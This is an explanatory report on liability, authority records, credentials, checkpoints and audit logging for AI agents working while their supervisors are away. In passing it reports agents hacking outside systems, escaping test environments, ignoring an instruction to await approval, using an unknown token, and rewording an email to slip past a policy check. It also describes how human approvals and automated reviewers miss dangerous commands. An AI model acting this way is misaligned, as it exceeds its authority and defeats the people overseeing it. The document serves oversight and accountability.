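The harbour was busy and the barge broke loose during working hours, so Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard. The employee had also given a false account of where he had been, which Hand took as a sign that he had no good excuse for being away.

Suppose the travel company's agent cancels 200 bookings a night and gets one in 400 wrong, and each error causes an average loss of $600. The expected loss is $300 a night. If a clerk already on duty could check each night's cancellations for $80, skipping the check looks careless. If the agent errs only once in 4,000 cancellations, the expected loss falls to $30 and the same check may be more than the law requires. A cheaper precaution, such as holding unusual cancellations until morning, might still be reasonable.

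Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic exactly, and few companies know the numbers. A company that keeps good logs can learn its agent's error rate, but a claimant may later use that rate to prove the company knew the risk. A company that never measures the rate can still be liable, because negligence also covers risks it should have known about. Measuring the errors and acting on them is probably safer, since a record of ignored errors is especially damaging evidence in court.

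The developer or vendor may also be liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, according to Dickinson Wright. Such claims can depend on whether the product was defective, regardless of what the supervisor did. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that a vendor of AI hiring software was the employer's agent. That theory is consistent with the Restatement because the alleged agent was the vendor, a company, rather than its software. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither established liability.

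### Hacking that nobody intended

Intent is the main obstacle to liability under computer-crime law. The central federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (GovInfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Two of the Act's damage offences also require intentional access, though one requires only recklessness about the damage and the other requires no particular mental state about it.

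A supervisor might ask an agent to collect competitors' prices overnight and learn in the morning that it broke into a competitor's server. She did not intend the break-in, and the agent has no intent of the kind the hacking statute was written for. According to Roll Call, Paul Ohm told senators at the September hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could support civil cases instead.

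Alston & Bird expects that if the supervisor had ordered the break-in, a court would treat the agent as her tool and find the intent in her instruction. The position is less clear if she gave a vague instruction to an agent she knew was good at hacking, because the court would have to decide whether the break-in was foreseeable enough that she knowingly took part in it. If neither she nor the developer could reasonably have expected the break-in, criminal intent would be very hard to prove. Alston & Bird adds that earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or permissions known to be excessive could change that assessment.

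A supervisor cannot protect herself by deliberately avoiding knowledge of what an agent did, because a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Switching off an agent's security alerts after two earlier break-ins might meet both conditions, but sleeping while the agent works does not.

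A victim can also bring a civil claim under the same Act, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000, which may include the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring data. The victim must sue within two years of the conduct or of discovering the damage. The claim still requires a violation of the Act, so the problem of intent remains. The Act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim who thinks the developer built the agent carelessly has to sue under another law.

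In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, entered customers' password-protected accounts with credentials the customers had supplied, and kept doing so after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. The trial court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction. As of July 2026, Perplexity's appeal was pending and a stay kept the injunction from taking effect.

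Alston & Bird observes that the court focused on what happened after Amazon revoked permission, rather than on whether a person had directed each visit. Once Perplexity had that notice, it could hardly claim that later visits were unexpected. The reasoning is less useful when an agent enters a stranger's system for the first time, because nobody has yet told its operator to stop.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

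Senator Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would address liability for hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes one test for operators, the people or companies that run an agent, and another for developers.

Provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to an operator that knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to provide reasonable safeguards. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

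The operator test does not make clear whose recklessness counts. Recklessness normally means that a person saw a serious risk and took it anyway, which is hard to say of software. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes the senator's earlier outline, which is clearer because it refers to reckless deployment by the user. On that reading, a court would focus on what risks the supervisor knew of and what she did about them before she left.

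The developer test is broader in one respect than Hawley's earlier outline, which described prosecuting companies that knew what their agents could do. "Had reason to know" can also cover a company that did not actually know. The difference may matter little for the largest developers, which test their models' hacking ability and publish the results. They would have more room to argue about whether their safeguards were reasonable. But that wording could decide the case for a small company that builds an agent on somebody else's model.

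The bill is still a proposal and creates no legal duty. Hawley's office described it as "announced" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, while Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and most of the other Republicans at Hawley's hearing stayed closer to the president's position than to Hawley's.

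The *AI LEAD Act*, an earlier proposal from the Senate Judiciary Committee, also has separate sections on developers and deployers, but it is not limited to hacking. According to the committee's summary, the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems. Federal and state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over, for example, defective design or failure to warn.

### Two suits against OpenAI

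Two plaintiffs have sued without waiting for Congress to act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access statute and its Unfair Competition Law after the company's agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. LASST argues that OpenAI cannot avoid the consequences by claiming that an AI did it.

According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to its published technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it held back for safety reasons. California's computer statute generally requires knowing access, so the dispute over intent is likely to arise here too. Both California laws also normally require private plaintiffs to have suffered a loss themselves, which may be a problem for a nonprofit whose systems the agents did not damage.

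Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on consumer protection grounds. He alleges that ChatGPT is unacceptably risky and wants the court to stop OpenAI from advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable, and from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. The complaint also alleges that by late September AI developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of their products bypassing guardrails, escaping test environments and behaving in similar ways.

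These are allegations, and Dickinson Wright reports no ruling on them. The Florida case had reached a request for a temporary injunction. If the case succeeds, it may establish more about how companies can describe and sell AI products than about who pays when an agent damages someone's system.

### When the customer is "solely responsible"

Contracts can shift the cost from AI developers to the businesses that use their systems. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make both developers and operators liable, but between the two, a clause like this leaves the operator to bear the loss.

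The clause does not bind people who never agreed to it. If the travel company's agent damages a hotel's reservation system, the hotel can still sue the developer where the law gives it a claim. But the clause may stop the travel company from recovering from the developer what it paid to the hotel or the passenger. If the terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses, the travel company might have to reimburse the developer.

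A clause written for a chatbot can have much larger consequences once the same model has access to bookings and money. A customer should therefore check whether the clause covers only the customer's reliance on the AI's answers or also the agent's actions, and whether there is an indemnity or a cap on what the developer will pay.

Legislatures can limit such clauses. The AI LEAD Act has a title on "unconscionable" limitations of liability, meaning terms so unfair that a court should not enforce them. The European Union goes further. For claims under its Product Liability Directive, a contract cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. This would not help a business customer whose losses are purely financial, because the directive does not cover such losses.

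Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warns that a consumer who asks an AI shopping agent to "book a good hotel in New York" may get a much more expensive room than she expected. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) is based on the assumption that agents will take legally binding actions, but the firm expects disputes when an agent misreads an instruction, exceeds its authority or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

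According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty. A program cannot owe a legal duty, so in practice the duty would have to bind the company that provides the agent. It could help a traveller whose agent chose a hotel because the hotel had paid the provider, but would help less if the agent had misunderstood what the traveller meant by a "good" hotel.

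### What the EU AI Act requires people to record

The EU AI Act has some of the most specific rules on logging, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These include many systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or decide whether they can receive public benefits. An agent that sorts job applications overnight would usually count as high-risk, while one that manages travel bookings probably would not.

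Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and significant changes to the system, monitor it after sale and follow its operation. The article doesn't specify which tool calls a company must store, so a developer can probably comply in several ways, some more useful to an investigator than others.

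Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deploying organisation for logs under its control. If the developer hosts the agent and the customer sees only a summary, the customer may control very little of the log. Before the agent starts work, the customer should find out how to obtain the rest.

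Article 26 also requires the deploying organisation to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. They do not have to watch every step, but naming a manager on a form is not enough if she has no training, cannot stop the agent or has too many agents to oversee. The organisation must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

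These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. A company that starts using a recruitment agent this autumn therefore does not yet have to keep its logs under these articles, though employment, data protection or industry rules may still require records.

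### How a missing log can change who wins

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so it can cover an AI agent. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The passenger could not recover the price of her ticket this way, and a company like PocketOS could not claim for its business database.

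Suppose a woman in Germany buys an agent in 2027 to tidy her family photographs. At ten past eleven one night, it shows her a list of folders with a clear warning, and she presses "approve" without reading it. She leaves the agent running overnight and finds in the morning that it has permanently deleted 9,000 pictures. She sues the developer and says the agent never asked her to confirm, because she has honestly forgotten that it did.

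If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The developer produces the log, which records the warning and her approval. She could still argue that the warning was confusing, but the agent seems to have worked as it should, and she probably loses.

Now suppose the developer has the log but refuses to hand it over, perhaps because it also exposes other errors. The court must then presume that the product was defective. It may also presume that the defect caused the damage, if the damage is typical of such a defect. The developer can rebut both presumptions, but its best evidence is the log it withheld. The woman probably wins, even though she approved the deletion.

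The result is less certain if the developer deleted the log after thirty days, before she complained. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a log that no longer exists may not count. She could argue instead that losing 9,000 pictures during ordinary use was an obvious malfunction, which also leads to a presumption of defect. She could also argue that the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and that a defect is at least likely. The developer could dispute either argument, but it could no longer show that she had pressed the button.

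The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. A developer would not have to hand over every customer's records to answer one claim. A court can also require the defendant to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. A developer that produces thousands of raw log entries might therefore also have to explain which entry records the approval and how it relates to the deletion.

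The directive is aimed at manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. If an organisation only uses an agent, national rules on contract and negligence normally govern its liability, though it may count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so people harmed by a company's carelessness with an agent must still prove their claims under each country's rules of evidence.

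### Keeping records for a claim that has not arrived

American courts usually require a party to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the passenger writes to complain, the travel company should suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs. Before then, routinely deleting logs after thirty days may be lawful, unless a contract or another rule requires the company to keep them longer.

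Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses irreplaceable electronic evidence that it should have taken reasonable steps to keep. The court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. It can presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that carelessly loses a log therefore risks lighter sanctions than one that destroys it to hide a mistake, though the other side may be unable to prove its case either way.

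Several bills would add duties or standards. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for AI agents, including for tamper-proof action logs, within a year of the bill becoming law. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors bidding for new contracts to meet them. Warner's bill would have the institute identify or develop standards for verifying what an agent did and whether its user had consented.

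The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu's office has promoted, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records. Those records would include the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and telemetry (the technical data it generates in operation). At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing group Apollo Research recommended also preserving an agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem.

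For companies deciding now which records to keep, Alston & Bird recommends permissions, prompts, system instructions, tool use, approvals, activity histories and security alerts. These can show what the company intended, what risks it knew about and what safeguards it had. They can also help a claimant, since a log that proves a supervisor set a sensible limit may also prove that she ignored six warnings that the agent had crossed it.

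A company could keep its logs for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum and still delete records it needs to answer a later claim. A civil claim under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can begin up to two years after the victim discovers the damage. Under the EU product directive, the injured person generally has three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The ordinary outer limit is ten years after the product reached the market.

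Keeping everything for ten years is not a good answer either, because logs often contain passengers' names, messages and payment details, and European data protection law does not allow a company to keep personal data longer than it needs to for the purpose it is using the data for. The company may be able to justify keeping a record of each state-changing action and its approval for several years, while deleting most of the surrounding messages much sooner.

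## Setting the agent's authority before leaving

Many of these legal questions depend on what the supervisor had told the agent to do, what it could access and which risks she knew about when she left. She can record most of this on one page.

Suppose an airline has moved its Boston to Lisbon flight on 20 November from 18:00 to 21:30, so the passengers on 46 of a travel company's bookings will miss their onward flights. On the evening of 11 November, Helen Marsh, the company's operations manager, wants an agent to find them later connections overnight. Before she goes home, she has to name the people responsible, write down the goal, limit the agent's access, choose the checkpoints and decide when the agent must stop.

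### Name one person to answer and a deputy to stop it

The person who answers for the task should be able to change the instruction and refuse to run the agent. This is usually the supervisor. A company could instead name the department head, who has more say over permissions but may not know what the agent is doing on a given night. It could also name a team, but then each member may assume that somebody else has read the instruction. For a single task, it is better to name one person, because the passenger and the director then know whom to ask.

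Marsh risks becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for settings she never chose. So the record should also show who set the agent's permissions, if she did not, and how many other agents she has running that night.

Marsh's deputy is Owen Price, the night duty manager. He has to be awake while the agent works and able to stop it from wherever he is. Summer Yue could not stop her agent remotely. Price and Marsh should try the stop control once before she leaves.

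Marsh could give Price the power only to stop the agent, or also to approve its requests. Stopping it takes little knowledge of the task, and a needless stop loses a few hours of work. But to approve a change, he would have to know why one flight suits a passenger better than another. Marsh therefore lets him stop the agent for any reason but approve only one kind of request, which she describes in the record.

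Closing the agent's session may not stop all the work, because the agent can hand parts of a job to other agents. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that withdrawing the first agent's access may not promptly cut off the others. One remedy is a credential that works only for a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage even if access is withdrawn late. Marsh can also forbid the agent to delegate, which has little disadvantage with only 46 bookings.

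### Write down the goal and its limits

"Sort out the Lisbon passengers" might be enough instruction for an experienced colleague, because they know the company doesn't strand families overnight to save on fares. An agent could follow the same instruction by cancelling and refunding all 46 bookings, so Marsh needs to describe the result she wants, the bookings the agent may change and the outcomes she rules out.

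She could give the agent a step-by-step procedure, or describe the result she wants and set limits. A procedure is easier to check afterwards, but it fails at the first booking that does not fit. An agent given a result and limits can handle odd cases, which is the main reason to use an agent instead of a script. If the steps are the same every time, a script is probably safer.

Vague words cause trouble in either form. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, note that "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and that an old instruction may no longer fit once the systems around it have changed. Marsh should use numbers where she can, replacing "a reasonable connection" with a wait in Lisbon of between 75 minutes and five hours.

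An unclear instruction can also leave the agent idle overnight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the reasons Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped on its own in a sample of 500,000 turns, where a turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. About 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access. These shares are rough because Claude classified the reasons. A supervisor at her desk can respond in a minute, but if she has gone home, the agent may wait until morning. Marsh can ask the agent to list its questions before she leaves.

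### Grant only the access the task needs

If the agent worked through Marsh's account, its access would far exceed its authority. The account lets her cancel any booking in the company, but she wants the agent only to find new connections for 46 of them. If the agent used her account to cancel somebody's honeymoon in Rome, the booking system would accept the command even though nobody had authorised it.

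South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies what the agent may do, from resource scoping, which specifies the data and tools it may use. People naturally describe tasks in plain language, but South and colleagues do not think a model interprets plain language reliably enough to enforce a limit by itself. Ordinary software can enforce a resource rule, such as making a folder read-only, even if a hidden instruction in a web page has misled the model. South and colleagues would therefore base the agent's limits on resource rules and treat plain-language limits as guidance.

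In one proposed scheme, the user writes the agent's rules in plain language, for example that it can work on one project's folders but not on the financial ones. A language model turns these into formal rules, which the user corrects and approves. The scheme's designers admit that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, especially in a long policy, and they leave testing this step to later work.

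Marsh can solve part of the problem by turning a limit on the task into a limit on resources. The booking system has no rule for "passengers who will miss their connection", but she can work out the list herself and give the agent access to only those 46 bookings.

The agent's spending needs a separate limit. South and colleagues advise against putting a credit card number in the agent's instructions and asking it to keep to a budget, because the budget then holds only if the model follows the instructions. A booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit is safer. A cap on each payment is not enough, because with a cap of $60 a booking, the agent could still spend $2,760 on the 46 bookings.

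*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets limits per transaction and in total, and checks them against the same organisational record that governs human staff. The system reserves the amount before the action goes ahead, so two agents working at once cannot both spend the last $60.

Narrow access takes effort to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. For one evening's work, Marsh may settle for a list of bookings and a spending cap, but a job that runs every night justifies more setup. She should also check which other credentials the agent could find. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody at the company knew about.

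### Use credentials that identify both the person and the agent

A program often identifies itself to an online service with a token, a small digital record that it presents instead of a password. The token contains statements called claims. In a token for delegated work, the "sub" claim identifies the person who gave the authority, and the "act" claim, short for actor, identifies the agent that is using it. In simplified form, the token for Marsh's task might contain:

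```
{
  "sub": "helen.marsh",
  "act": { "sub": "rebooking-agent" },
  "scope": "bookings:read flights:search seats:hold",
  "exp": 1794488400
}
```

The "scope" line limits the agent to reading bookings, searching for flights and holding seats. The last line is the expiry time, 08:00 in Boston on 12 November, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

South and colleagues describe how to set up delegation with OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the login and permission standards that many websites already use:

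1. The user logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is, and receives an ID token about herself.
2. She registers the agent, which has an ID token of its own. This may include details such as the agent's capabilities and known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how she can withdraw it.
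4. The booking system, or any other service the agent approaches, checks the tokens before granting access.

Without such an arrangement, agents often work under the user's own login, which South calls impersonation. The booking system would then record that Helen Marsh held a seat at 03:04, and nobody could tell from the entry whether she or the agent had done it. The agent would have all her permissions, and the booking system could not apply stricter rules to it because both would use the same login. To lock the agent out, Price would probably have to lock Marsh out too.

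Delegated credentials may require Marsh to sign in to each service separately, and they may let the identity provider track which services the agent visits. An agent that clicks through web pages as a person would can bypass the controls these credentials provide. A valid token also proves only that Marsh delegated certain powers, not that the agent used them sensibly. An agent with a valid token could still hold 40 seats on flights that leave before the passengers land.

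If a service does not support delegation, the company can give the agent a separate account and record Marsh as the person responsible for it. This keeps much of the benefit of delegation, as long as the activity log links each approval to the person who gave it.

### Put checkpoints before the harm

Approving every step is less safe than it looks, because people soon stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably for harmless commands.

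Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it used the study to support a feature that replaces manual approval. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose by clicking "yes". But that was equally true at the start of a session, so fatigue is the most likely reason for the decline, unless the people who saw the command late differed in some other way.

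The feature is an automated reviewer that checks each action before it runs, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. In a blog post about the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that nobody can safely click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the reviewer still missed 11%. He would rather keep the agent away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the reviewer is best suited to the routine steps between checkpoints.

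People seem to examine a whole proposal more closely than one more step. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its single permission requests, though plans may give people more to disagree with. Still, Marsh would do well to read the agent's plan before she goes home and approve one list in the morning, instead of answering 46 separate requests.

Anthropic's study of autonomy covers interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

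The data come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, between late 2025 and early 2026. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some people may have switched it off only because they disliked it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many of these users were probably still at the screen. The rise in interruptions is therefore little reassurance for an absent supervisor like Marsh, who can't interrupt an agent while she is asleep.

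Whoever delegates the work has to decide in advance where the agent will wait for a person. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects anyone other than the person who delegated it. They write that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late".

Suppose the agent is buying a plane ticket. It finds a flight, holds a seat, charges the company's card and receives the ticket. If it asks Price after the hold but before the charge, he can refuse at no cost and the hold will lapse. Once the card has been charged, he can only accept the purchase or try to recover the money. The same applies to a message, which nobody can take back once a passenger has read it.

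The request should show Price the old flight, the new flight and the exact cost, and his approval should be valid only for that transaction. Otherwise, if the fare rose, the agent might use his approval of a $48 change to make a $480 one. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this by cryptographically binding a user's authorisation to the contents of the transaction.

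A few well-placed checkpoints need not slow the agent much. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 calls would include about eight irreversible ones. Claude judged each call separately, without seeing the whole task. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible calls is probably higher for an agent that writes to passengers and changes their tickets.

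### Decide when the agent must stop and whom it must reach

Marsh can express some stopping rules as numbers, such as three system errors in a row, a spending cap or a finishing time. The harness should enforce these, because an agent can ignore instructions, as Yue's did when told to wait for her approval. In Claude Code, for example, the agent goes back to asking a person if the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

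Other stops depend on the agent recognising that something is unusual. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests it can partly recognise its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Marsh should therefore list the exceptions she can foresee, such as children travelling alone.

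She also has to decide when the agent should stop the whole job and when it should only set one booking aside. If no suitable flight exists for one family, the agent can leave that booking for the morning and carry on with the others. If it finds that it can open bookings outside the list, it should stop altogether, because something is wrong with its access.

An agent with an urgent question can use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard South describes, to send a request to somebody's phone and continue with other work until they answer. Too many requests to Price's phone would cause the same approval fatigue, so the agent should hold anything that can wait until morning.

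The record must also cover what the agent should do if nobody answers. For the Lisbon bookings, it should treat no reply as a refusal, because the flights are nine days away and an unchanged booking can still be fixed. If the flight left in two hours, doing nothing could be worse than acting without approval, and Marsh would need a second person on call.

### How this compares with published guidance

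In January 2026 Singapore launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The digital ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as a guide for organisations that deploy agents. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) lists four steps: organisations should assess risks and limit the agent's powers, ensure human accountability at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly through transparency and training.

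The Singaporean authority that developed the framework also warns, according to Computer Weekly, that people tend to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable in the past. Unlike approval fatigue, which comes from too many requests, this problem can affect a supervisor who sees only one a week. Under the framework, organisations should also tell users what the agent can do and give them a contact point in case it malfunctions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Marsh's passengers need a contact point too, because they will be the first to notice a bad connection.

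Researchers, AI developers and government institutes from several countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and identified ten principles for managing agents. Four of them apply to Marsh's preparations: least privilege (no more access than the task needs), a traceable identity for the agent, the ability to interrupt it, and human oversight. The participants noted that the methods for some principles are much more mature than for others. They also concluded that no single party can make agents reliable, because responsibility is spread across developers, deploying organisations, cloud providers and open-source projects. Naming one person for a task is consistent with this, because Marsh answers for how she used the agent that night, not for how the developer trained it.

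The EU AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems are more specific about the person overseeing the system, who must have competence, training, authority and support. The rules probably do not cover travel bookings, but these four requirements are a good test of whether Marsh and Price are the right people to name.

Anthropic argues that it is too early for regulators to prescribe particular forms of oversight, and that a duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from less friction. Its argument is still consistent with Singapore's emphasis on critical points, but it does not justify having no checkpoints.

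### A completed authority record

Marsh's record for the Lisbon bookings might look like this:

| Entry | Night of 11–12 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Task | Find later onward flights from Lisbon for the 46 bookings on the attached list. |
| Answers for the task | Helen Marsh, operations manager. She also set the agent's permissions. She has no other agents running tonight. |
| Deputy | Owen Price, night duty manager, on shift from 20:00 to 08:00. He may stop the agent for any reason. He and Marsh tested the stop control at 20:10. |
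| Result wanted | A held seat for every passenger, to the same final destination, arriving on 21 November, after a wait in Lisbon of 75 minutes to five hours. People on the same booking stay together. |
| Out of bounds | Cancelling or refunding a booking, changing the Boston to Lisbon flight, or passing work to another agent. |
| Access | The 46 listed bookings and the flight search, through the agent's own credential, which names Marsh as the person delegating and expires at 08:00. No access to card numbers. |
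| May do without asking | Search for flights, hold and release seats, and draft messages to passengers. |
| Needs approval first | Changing a ticket, sending a message or spending money. Marsh will review one list at 08:00, with the unusual cases at the top, and issue a new permission for the changes she accepts. The seat holds last 24 hours. |
| Overnight exception | If the airline will not hold the last suitable seat, the agent may ask Price to approve the ticket change. Limits: $60 per booking and $900 in total. Each approval covers one change. |
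| Leave for Marsh | Children travelling alone, passengers who need assistance, and bookings with no flight inside the limits. |
| Must stop and alert Price | Three system errors in a row, more than 80 seat holds, or access to any booking not on the list. The agent finishes at 06:00 in any case. |
| If Price does not answer | After 20 minutes, leave that booking unchanged and go on to the next. If the agent has stopped altogether, it stays stopped until he or Marsh restarts it. |
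| Contact for passengers | Every message will include the booking reference, the operations desk's phone number and a note that an AI agent prepared the change. |
| Authorised by | Helen Marsh, 11 November 2026, 20:25. Version 1. |

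## What the activity log must contain and how it is protected

Marsh's one-page record shows what she allowed the agent to do overnight, but not what it did. If a passenger complains in December that the company put her and her son on different flights, Marsh will need the activity log to find out whether the agent split the booking and who approved the change.

Most harnesses already write some kind of log, but often for programmers, who mainly want to know which step failed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for a log that people can use to answer for an agent's work. Its example is an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

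An investigator has to establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, which people and programs were responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Each condition corresponds to one of these tasks. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without records good enough for such an investigation. That is a little too strong, because a customer may have her own evidence, like the screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's answer, but a company can hardly rely on its customers to keep its records.

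### Recording each action and the whole run

An action is recoverable if an investigator can reconstruct it from the log. An agent's query to the customer database is not recoverable if the log records that it happened at 14:02, but not which customer the agent looked up or what the database returned. If customer information is later disclosed, the investigator can't tell whether it came from that query.

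Nian and colleagues measure coverage and fidelity separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the log contains for those actions. If reconstructing an action takes four details (the tool, the time, the input and the result), a log with only the tool and the time for every action has 100% coverage but 50% fidelity. A company that claims to log everything may mean only that every action appears in the log.

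Both measures depend on which actions the company counts as relevant. These should include actions that only read information as well as those that change something, because the disclosure in the email example probably began with a read.

Even full entries for the query and the email can mislead an investigator who does not know what happened in between. In the example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the new version. The run looks routine if the log contains only the email that was sent. An investigator who can also see the blocked attempt can ask whether the agent removed the forbidden information or just reworded it to get past the check, and whether the person who approved the second version knew about the first.

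The log has to cover the whole run, including errors, refusals, retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. The length of any gap also matters, because a log that misses one phase in ten may be missing one step or a thousand.

A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the log contains no retry, the agent may not have retried, or the harness may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that marking the start and end of each phase may help. The harness can similarly write one entry before each call and another after it. If the connection fails during a payment, the log will at least show that the agent tried to pay.

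### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose the company requires approval before the email tool is used. An investigator who checks the log against this rule may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log does not contain enough information to decide.

Nian and colleagues state the proposition that a rule is undecidable from a log if a field needed to decide it is missing from the entries for every step that could help to decide it, such as the approval and the sending of the email. There must be at least one such step for the proposition to apply.

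Deciding the rule requires every field in F, and the investigator can collect only the fields that the entries for S contain. If a field in F is missing from all of those entries, she cannot decide the rule, however many events the harness has logged.

For the approval rule, F includes which draft the agent sent and when, and which draft the person approved and when. Suppose the harness saves all of this except the approval time. After a year the log contains 10,000 emails, each marked "approved". Nobody can show from the log that any of them complied, because the rule requires approval before sending and each approval might have come afterwards. More entries of the same kind would not fix this. The harness would have to record approval times, which would help only for later emails.

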